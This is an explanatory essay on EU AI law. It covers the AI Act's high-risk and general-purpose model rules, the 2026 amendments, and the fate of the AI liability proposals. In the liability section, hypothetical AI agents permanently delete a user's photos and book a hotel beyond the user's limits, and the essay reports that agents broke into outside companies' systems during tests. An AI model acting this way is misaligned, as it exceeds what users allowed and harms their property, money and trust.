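| 13 | Instructions | The start-up tells the supermarket how accurate the tool is, including for particular groups of people |
| 14 | Human oversight | A recruiter can understand, overrule and stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy and resists errors and attacks |

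Article 17 also requires a quality management system with thirteen elements, including test procedures and a list of who is responsible for what. Small companies can meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way.

Some of these requirements mostly produce paperwork, but the one on data is substantive. The start-up has to consider where its customers will use the tool, because it may work well for applicants in Portugal and badly for those in Finland. Kaminski and Selbst give an American example. Wisconsin courts were using a tool to predict reoffending, although the state's Supreme Court noted in 2016 that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

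To test the tool for bias against applicants from ethnic minorities, the start-up needs to know which applicants belong to those minorities. Data protection law generally restricts the use of such information, but Article 4a makes an exception if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The start-up must protect the information, share it with nobody, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended the exception to deployers, so the supermarket can test the tool too, but it doesn't have to.

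### The start-up checks its own work

For every area in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The start-up checks its quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool in a public EU database. It keeps the documents for ten years in case an authority asks for them, but no authority has to approve them before the sale.

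Biometric systems need an outside assessment unless the provider has followed harmonised standards. AI in products such as lifts follows the procedure in that product's safety law, which often involves a notified body. An outside inspector may therefore check software that stops a lift, but not hiring software that could unfairly reject thousands of women. The EU's data protection authorities asked unsuccessfully for outside assessment while the Act was a draft. Kaminski and Selbst find it even more surprising that providers of AI for critical infrastructure can also check their own systems.

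Some product laws narrow this difference by letting a maker skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments confirm that a maker can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, as long as it has also followed standards covering all the AI requirements.

### After the sale

The start-up has to keep collecting information on how the tool performs. The supermarket has to follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the tool turns out to present a risk, the supermarket must stop using it and tell the start-up and the authorities.

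The provider must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination can count as an incident just as a lift's brake failure can. Discrimination is much harder to notice, because a biased ranking looks like any other list of names until somebody compares the results for men and women.

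National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the training data, and can order the start-up to fix the tool or withdraw it. They can also fine companies that break the high-risk requirements up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the start-up has a turnover of €2 million, it risks a fine of at most €60,000, so losing the right to sell its only product is probably the greater threat.

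The start-up has to repeat the conformity assessment if it makes a substantial modification, such as adding a feature that scores video interviews, unless it planned for the change in the first assessment. A modification is substantial if it affects the tool's purpose or its compliance with the requirements.

The rules also have a large exception for systems already on sale. If the start-up lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The European Union presented this as a clarification of the existing grace period. The exception makes sense for a lift, which owners would not want to rebuild after installation. For software, it gives the start-up a reason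 to release a version in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged, even if it later discovers how to make the rankings fairer. Most software changes too often for this to work for long, but it is unclear how large a change must be to count as significant.

### The parts that are not product law

The **prohibited practices** in Article 5 are illegal however well the provider has tested its system. If the new video feature inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, it would probably fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work. Kaminski and Selbst think the list mostly reflects well-known news stories, such as social scoring in China.

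The newest prohibition has more in common with product law. Since 2 December 2026, it has covered AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it builds a system for this purpose. Under a second test, similar to those in product law, a provider also breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

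**Transparency duties** apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. Since August 2026, any applicants the start-up's chatbot interviews have had to know that they are talking to a machine. From December 2027, the supermarket will also have to tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Some deployers must carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before first using the system. They must identify who could be harmed and how, and plan what to do if that happens. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to do an assessment before using the ranking tool but the supermarket would not, even though applicants to either could suffer the same discrimination.

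*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Parliament, found that this assessment often duplicates one that data protection law already requires. The two assessments have different procedures and supervisors. The 2026 amendments let the council reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

Finally, the Act gives people two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who thinks someone has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. Under Article 86, the rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role in its decision and the main elements of that decision. She might learn that a gap in her employment history counted against her. The Act doesn't entitle her to a new decision, and other laws govern compensation.

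The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply until December 2027, so she probably can't use it yet. The exception for systems already on sale also seems to remove this right, since it exempts both providers and deployers from everything except the bans. Kaminski and Selbst report that a court in Sofia has already asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 helps a customer who wants to know how software calculated a phone bill. Phone bills don't obviously fall under Annex III, so we may learn more from the case about the demand for explanations than about the Act.

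### How much discrimination is acceptable?

A standard can specify how quickly a lift has to stop, but it is much harder to write one for the ranking tool.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have worked in a warehouse before. The tool shortlists 80% of the experienced applicants of each sex and nobody else, which makes 40 men and 24 women. Experienced men and women have the same chance of making the shortlist, but the overall chance is 40% for men and 24% for women. To equalise the overall chances without changing the shortlist's length, the tool would have to choose 32 men and 32 women, but only 30 women have warehouse experience.

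An engineer can measure both kinds of equality exactly, but which kind matters, and how large a gap is tolerable, depends on whether the job really requires experience, and perhaps on whether women lack it because warehouses used to turn them away.

EU equality law sets no numerical threshold either. A requirement that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, which courts decide case by case. Article 9, however, requires the start-up to decide what risk is acceptable before it sells the tool. Kaminski and Selbst object that legality under EU law normally depends on whether somebody has violated a right, not on whether the harm stays below a certain level. Graux and colleagues similarly conclude that the Act "stretches traditional product safety logic" into areas such as human rights, where the usual methods of assessment may not work well.

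Harmonised standards are supposed to clarify the Act's vague requirements. But the organisations that write them are private, and a large technology company can pay an expert to attend their meetings more easily than a women's rights group can. Two early critics of the draft Act, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, wrote that using standards to govern fundamental rights puts a "constitutional bomb" under a system that otherwise works well for products. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the standard-setting process is.

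### The standards are late

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, to produce the AI standards by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were supposed to start. In October 2025 the two organisations announced exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which covers one of the central requirements, was still a draft in May 2026.

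The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. It came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Its subjects include consultation on fundamental rights and estimating the impact on the people affected, according to a description by BSI, the British standards body (*BS EN 18286:2026*, 2026).

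This helps the start-up, but it mostly concerns how a company organises its work. The start-up could have excellent procedures for measuring bias and still not know how much bias is acceptable.

The law can apply before the standards are ready, since following them is voluntary. But without them, the start-up would have to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means and defend its answer to an authority. A large company can more easily pay lawyers to do this.

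### A product or a bureaucratic process?

Even perfect standards might miss problems caused by how an employer uses the tool. Suppose the tool passes every test, but the supermarket interviews only the top 20 applicants and gives one recruiter an afternoon to review 300 rankings. The woman ranked 212th may have lost her chance because of the cut-off and the rushed review, not a software fault.

Cases like this are behind Kaminski and Selbst's complaint that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys rather than bureaucratic systems for making decisions. The start-up designs the human oversight and writes the instructions. The supermarket must follow those instructions and assign the oversight to people with the right training and authority. Each is responsible for its own part, but arguably nobody is responsible for how the software and the recruiter work together.

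The choice of a product law also affects who enforces it, and an agency that specializes in products such as radios may know little about discrimination. In 2024 Finland planned to divide the work among ten existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and some other countries chose their data protection authorities.

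The third part of the complaint concerns the courts. Under EU data protection law, people can sue both the company that misused their data and the authority that failed to act, and national courts can refer the legal questions to the Court of Justice. The AI Act gives the applicant no comparable right to sue, and national law determines whether she can take the market surveillance authority to court, so fewer cases about her rights under the Act are likely to reach the Court of Justice.

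### The replies

The main reply is that the Act was never meant to be the only law protecting fundamental rights. The applicant can still sue the supermarket under equality law, and a CE marking does not make discrimination legal. If software alone made the decision, data protection law also gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Kaminski and Selbst accept that these other laws partly justify the product approach.

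The Act can also make those laws easier to use. The documentation and logs it requires may contain evidence that a rejected applicant could not collect herself. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain this material under Article 77. Since the 2026 amendments, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority, which may slow them down. They keep any direct powers under other laws.

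A second reply is that the Commission, rather than private organisations, decides whether a standard takes legal effect. It first reviews each one against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains. If a standard does too little for fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. In March 2024, in a case mostly about toys, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public had a right to see the ones at issue.

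Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will be strict. It is not a human rights body, and the Court has twice struck down the Commission's arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they violated fundamental rights. The worry is reasonable, but it does not call the Commission's power into question.

These replies largely answer the charge that engineers will decide what counts as discrimination, since courts can still overrule the engineers. They help the start-up less, because it has to choose a threshold years before any court reviews it. The other laws help the applicant only if she suspects that something went wrong. The product check does not depend on her suspicions, so it seems better to keep it and add stronger duties for employers than to replace it. For example, the EU could extend the fundamental rights impact assessment to all employers that use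 such tools.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The preamble attributes the delay in applying those rules to late standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

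| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Section A of Annex I: the AI Act's requirements apply directly | Section B: similar requirements will apply through machinery law |
| Other products in Section A, such as toys and lifts | The AI Act's requirements apply in full | The Commission can limit them where the product's own law protects people equally well |
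| Safety components | No express exclusion for convenience features | Features used only for things like convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger people |

The change for machinery matters most for the product approach. For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. For those in Section B, which now includes machinery as well as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

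This strengthens the product approach for care robots that count as machinery, the kind of robot the 2017 resolution was about. The manufacturer will follow one safety law, with one set of procedures, for both the robot's arm and its software.

But the change also splits the AI Act's rules by sector. In 2021 the Commission had rejected separate rules for each sector, partly because they might define AI differently and take too long to write. The amendments reduce the risk of inconsistency, because the AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, and the new requirements must give a consistent level of protection. Delay is still a risk, and if the Commission misses its deadline, as the standards organisations missed theirs, AI in machinery will have to meet only the ordinary machinery rules. The Commission could split the Act further by using its power to limit the requirements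 for toys, lifts and other products, although it is not allowed to use that power to reduce the overall level of protection.

The ranking tool stays fully under the AI Act because no older product law covers recruitment software. As more physical products move to their own safety laws, the Act's high-risk rules will increasingly be about software that makes or influences decisions about people. The product model fits this software worst, but the amendments barely changed the basic requirements for it.

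## What happened to the liability proposals?

The AI Act has no liability rules of its own, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) points out in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*. A company that breaks the Act may have to pay a fine, but none of that money goes to the person it harmed. The Parliament had asked for a separate law on liability in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the Act.

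### Parliament's second attempt

The request is in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution the European Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, members gave up the idea of electronic persons. They reasoned that harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Even when the harm can't be traced to a particular human decision, the law can still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. The liability experts had argued much the same in 2019.

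The Parliament attached a draft regulation aimed at operators. Like the experts, it covered both the company that uses a system and the one that continuously supplies its data and support. Their liability would depend on the type of system:

| | High-risk systems on an official list | All other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Fault, which the court presumes |
| Main defence | Force majeure, such as an earthquake | The operator chose a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates |
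| Insurance | Compulsory | No requirement |
| Maximum payment | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage and some financial losses | Whatever national law provides |

Operators could not escape liability in either case by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This was a considerable change from 2017, when the Parliament had treated autonomy as a reason to consider a new kind of legal person.

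Parliament also changed its position on caps. The 2017 resolution allowed limits on compensation only for property damage, but the 2020 draft also capped compensation for injuries, with a single cap shared by everyone hurt in the same incident. If a driverless bus injured ten people who each lost €500,000, the €2 million cap would leave them with €200,000 each.

Under this draft, the care company would have owed the neighbour in the care-robot example his full €250,000 loss if care robots were on the list, because the loss was far below the €1 million cap for property. If they were not on the list, the company would have had to pay unless it proved that it had been careful.

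### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission answered on 28 September 2022 with two proposals. One would replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defects. The other, the *AI Liability Directive*, would cover fault-based claims against anyone, including companies that merely use AI.

The Commission postponed the decision on strict liability for operators to a review five years after member states had put the directive into national law. In the Commission's consultation, consumer organisations and academics had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses that responded thought it disproportionate. The Commission decided to start with rules on proof, which it called a "minimally invasive approach".

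These rules were meant for cases like that of the job applicant whom the start-up's software ranked 212th. To win a fault claim against the start-up, she would have to prove that it had been careless, for example by not checking its training data for bias. She would also have to prove that this carelessness had lowered her ranking and that the low ranking had caused her loss.

Article 3 would have helped her get evidence. She would first ask the start-up for material such as its bias test results. If it refused, a court could order it to hand them over, provided she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court would have to protect trade secrets and limit the order to what was necessary. She could ask for the order before suing, so the results could also help her decide whether to sue the start-up or the supermarket. If she sued the start-up and it disobeyed the order, the court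 would presume that it had broken the duty she was trying to prove, though the start-up could still produce evidence to the contrary.

Article 4 dealt with the **causal link** between the carelessness and the ranking. Even if the applicant could prove that the start-up had skipped its bias checks, she might be unable to show how this affected one score among thousands. The court would presume that it had, on three conditions:

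1. The start-up had broken a duty that directly protects people against this kind of harm. A failure to file a form with an authority would not count.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking.
3. The applicant had proved that the ranking caused her loss.

The start-up could rebut the presumption by showing that its mistake could not have caused the harm.

Both articles depended heavily on the AI Act. A court could order disclosure only for high-risk systems, largely because the Act requires companies to keep documentation and logs for them. EU Law Analysis (2023) notes that the draft AI Act did not itself provide for this kind of disclosure. For claims against the provider of a high-risk system, the breach in the first condition also had to be a breach of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on data. The directive would therefore have let victims use breaches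 of these safety requirements to support their claims in court.

This dependence on the AI Act had drawbacks for victims. If the applicant had enough evidence from the documentation and logs to prove the causal link herself, the court would not presume it. For systems that were not high-risk, she would get no disclosure under the directive, and the court would presume the link only if it thought proving it was excessively difficult. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment tools until December 2027, she would have had few AI Act breaches to rely on before then.

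The proposal also created no new right to compensation. If national law did not compensate the applicant's loss, easier proof would not help her.

### The objections and the withdrawal

The Parliament's internal market committee thought the directive was "premature and unnecessary", since the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had only just become law. According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, the committee also feared a heavy burden on small companies and more lawsuits, especially those funded by outside investors. It criticised the Commission's impact assessment for using hypothetical scenarios instead of real data. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that the centre-right, liberal and Patriots groups supported this opinion. According to Euronews (2025), tech companies also argued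 that the new Product Liability Directive already covered the problem, while consumer groups wanted the extra rules.

One liberal member said that many of the people she had met knew of no case that existing law would fail to cover (Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). But there would also be few known cases if victims were not suing because proof was too expensive, which was the Commission's worry. Existing law could also cover a claim that the victim was unable to prove. Still, the Commission had little direct evidence that victims were giving up.

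The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, on 11 February, that it planned to withdraw the proposal. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), on 6 October. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would assess whether to make a new one or try another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

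The Commission had some reason to think agreement was unlikely. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the file's history, records that the Council had held only preliminary discussions more than two years after the proposal. But Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing, and the Commission gave up before anyone had really tested whether a deal was possible.

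Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) considers another explanation, pressure from the United States. Vice President JD Vance had just criticised the EU's AI rules at a summit in Paris. According to the article, this may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). But ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies with 27 national systems.

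Virkkunen was right that the directive would have left many differences between national laws. Each country would have kept its own definition of fault and could have adopted rules more favourable to victims. But without the directive, all of those differences remain, along with the differences in rules of proof that it would have reduced. Her argument is a better case for a regulation, which the Parliament had asked for in 2020, than for having no law.

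Some members and governments tried to save the proposal (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The attempt ended on 3 December 2025, when the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

### The new Product Liability Directive

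The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the other 2022 proposal as the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It settles the old question of whether software is a product. Software now counts as one, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Pure information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

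The definition of a defect now also covers products that lack the safety the law requires, and courts must consider a product's ability to learn after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This addresses much of the Parliament's 2017 concern about learning robots.

A manufacturer can no longer use the old defence that a defect probably appeared after sale if the defect comes from software or an update while the product is still within the manufacturer's **control**. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It can also control components from other companies. For example, a television maker that presents a video app as part of its television is liable for the app's defects, even if the customer has to download the app from another company's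 website.

The directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to issue updates. But a manufacturer that still controls a product is liable if the lack of a necessary safety update makes it defective. If the owner carelessly fails to install an update, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although the 2019 experts wanted to remove this defence. Under the new wording, knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product seems to count against the manufacturer. Member states can also exclude the defence for particular types of product. A company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI would learn, and it is unclear how courts will reconcile that argument with the preamble.

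The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Once she has sued and presented a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand. This applies to every product, not just high-risk AI, but she can't use it before suing, as she could have under the withdrawn proposal. The directive also tells courts when to presume what she cannot prove:

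| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use | The defect |
| The product is defective, and this kind of damage is typical of the defect | The causal link |
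| Proof is excessively difficult, but the defect or the causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she has shown to be likely |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The second keeps part of the link between safety law and liability that the AI Liability Directive would have created. For example, if the law requires a product to keep logs and it does not, the court will presume that it is defective. The last presumption is mainly for complex products like AI. A claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

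A claimant can sue the manufacturer and the maker of any defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. A shop is liable only if none of these businesses can be identified in the EU and the shop fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. A business that substantially modifies a product on its own initiative and then sells it is liable as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable, she can claim the whole amount from any of them. But a company that only uses the product, such as a hospital or a care company, is not liable under the directive.

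A claimant generally has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. No contract or national law can cap the compensation, which rules out the ceilings the Parliament suggested in 2017 and 2020.

### What damage does it cover?

| Covered | Not covered |
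|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Distress on its own |
| Damage to property, even if the owner also uses it for work | The defective product itself; property that the owner uses only for work |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Data that the owner uses for work, even partly; data leaks |
| Financial losses that result from covered damage, such as lost wages after an injury | Purely financial loss; invasion of privacy; discrimination |

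Only human beings can be victims under the directive, so a company whose factory burns down has to use other laws, which remain available to everyone. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell lists contract law, privacy law and intellectual property law among the rules that must complement the liability directives.

Three cases show how much liability depends on the kind of damage. In each, the product goes on the market in 2027 in a country that has put the directive into national law.

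Marta buys a robot lawnmower from a Chinese manufacturer. The mower's importer is in Rotterdam, and a small Estonian company wrote the software that recognises obstacles. After an update, the mower drives over her foot. Her medical bills and lost wages come to €30,000.

Marta can recover the whole €30,000, plus compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law provides it. Because the manufacturer supplied the update, it can't argue that the mower was safe when it left the factory. Driving over a foot is probably an obvious malfunction, and a cut foot is typical of such a defect, so she may not need an engineer to prove her case. She can sue the importer if she doesn't want to pursue a company in China. She can also sue the Estonian company if the obstacle software was the defective part. To get a refund for the mower itself, she would have to go to the shop under ordinary consumer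 law.

Jonas subscribes to an AI agent and asks it to free up space on his laptop. The agent permanently deletes ten years of family photographs, and a specialist charges him €800 to recover them.

If the agent is defective, the company that sells it owes Jonas the €800. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a German-language article for small businesses, notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies either. If the agent runs on another company's AI model and a defect in that model caused the deletion, Jonas may be able to sue that company as a component manufacturer.

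The harder question is whether the agent is defective. People can probably expect an agent to ask before permanently deleting personal photographs, and a warning in the terms of service does not make an unsafe product safe. But if Jonas had told it to delete the whole folder without asking, he would have a weak case. He would also get nothing if he could restore the photographs from a free backup, since he would have lost no money. If the specialist could not recover them, most of his loss would be sentimental, and national law would determine whether he could be compensated for it. If Jonas were a photographer and also used the pictures for work, the directive would not cover them.

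Elena asks an agent to book a hotel in June for at most €600. It books a non-refundable room in July for €2,400. She can't go, and the hotel won't return the money.

Elena recovers nothing under the directive, even though the agent was plainly faulty and she could prove it, because she has lost only money. She could bring a contract claim against the company that sold her the agent, but her chances would depend on what the company promised and whether its terms limit liability fairly. She would have little claim against the hotel, which only accepted a booking that looked normal. Her bank may not help either. On 13 October 2026, the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

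The AI Liability Directive would probably not have helped Elena much. It did not cover contract claims, and its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, which a travel agent of this kind is unlikely to be. It could have made a fault claim easier to prove, but some countries, including Germany, seldom compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness outside a contract.

The job applicant lost more from the withdrawal, because the new Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination. The withdrawn proposal would have helped her get evidence and prove the causal link, since the tool that ranked her is high-risk. She can still sue the supermarket under equality law.

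### Which countries are ready?

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Three days before the deadline, Germany has a new law in place, which its parliament passed on 8 October and its government published on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consulted on it until 12 November, but the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

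If a country is late in passing a law to put the directive into effect, its residents may go without some of the new protection for a while, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until such a law exists. If Jonas lived in Austria, he would therefore have to rely on its 1988 product liability law, which the courts would have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they could. He might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Januschewsky advises small software companies not to count on any delay, and thinks the new liability rules matter more to them than the AI Act.

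Even in Germany, the change will be gradual, because a lawnmower that went on sale in November stays under the old rules. But if an update or the machine's own continuous learning later modifies it substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment, so the new rules would probably apply.

### Should the EU try again?

The dispute over AI liability resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In a debate on 22 October, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

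Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a somewhat similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

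Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, parts of which did not apply yet. She thought the socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet". *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had also said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin the week before that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

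The two sides do not split strictly along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that Voss, from the centre-right group, was among the members who saw gaps in the law. Uuk said they were concerned that ordinary people and European businesses are not fully protected when a large AI company's experiments cause harm.

Van Sparrentak's comparison supports her case less than it seems to, because the new Product Liability Directive will make a manufacturer liable if its AI product causes a house fire, just as it does for the charger. The case for a new law is stronger for losses the directive doesn't cover, such as Elena's €2,400, the applicant's discrimination claim, or a company's cost of repairing its systems after an agent breaks in.

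Kokalari's answer does not address those losses, since the AI Act provides no compensation. The opponents' better argument is that the EU should see how courts apply the new Product Liability Directive before adding to it. Waiting makes sense for the directive's untested parts, such as the presumptions for complex products, but less sense for the losses it expressly excludes, because courts cannot add them.

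Bringing back the 2022 text unchanged would fill only some of these gaps. It covered companies as well as individuals, and any kind of damage that national law compensates. But victims would still have to prove fault, and they could use it to obtain evidence only about high-risk systems. Many agents are not high-risk, so a law meant for them would need a different test for when a company must disclose its records.

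## How does the AI Act cover general-purpose models, and what does it leave out?

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. People can use the same language model to rank job applicants, translate a menu or write a computer virus. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, and a developer that stated no high-risk purpose would have had very few duties. If a supermarket chain had used the model to rank applicants, the chain would have become the provider and been responsible for training data it had never seen.

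The Parliament and the Council dealt with this by adding a separate chapter on models, Articles 51 to 56. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### How the model rules got into the Act

The Council was the first to address the problem. In November 2021, during Slovenia's presidency, it drafted an article that would have kept the Act from applying to a general-purpose system merely because somebody put it on the market. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would have become its provider. The draft made the problem explicit but did not solve it, and it would have suited large developers much better than their customers.

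In 2022 the Council changed direction. Its agreed position of 6 December would have applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A developer could have avoided the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith. The Council still treated the system as a product, but one with many possible purposes. It is hard to see how these requirements would have worked, since a developer can hardly check that its data represent job applicants in Finland, patients in Spain and benefit claimants in Poland all at once.

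OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for a Brussels think tank, attributes the separate rules for models to the appearance of ChatGPT and similar products during the negotiations. Lawmakers had seen the gap a year before ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT probably convinced them that the high-risk rules could not fill it.

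The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted to impose duties on the developers of all "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data, involve independent experts, register the model and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train it. These duties would have applied whatever the model was used for.

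In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, at first without penalties. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. That month Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act had started as a product-safety law and should become one again.

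The three governments had a point about the ranking tool, which is dangerous mainly because of what an employer uses it for. But a fault in one model can affect thousands of systems whose builders can't inspect the model. An ordinary chatbot with no high-risk purpose can also be dangerous, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have some binding duties, and developers of the most capable models would have more. The three governments got a code of practice that developers could help write, but the duties behind it were compulsory and carried fines. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha later signed the code.

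### Duties for every model, and more for a few

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing its training took.

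The duties in Article 53 apply to all providers, with an exemption for some open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55.

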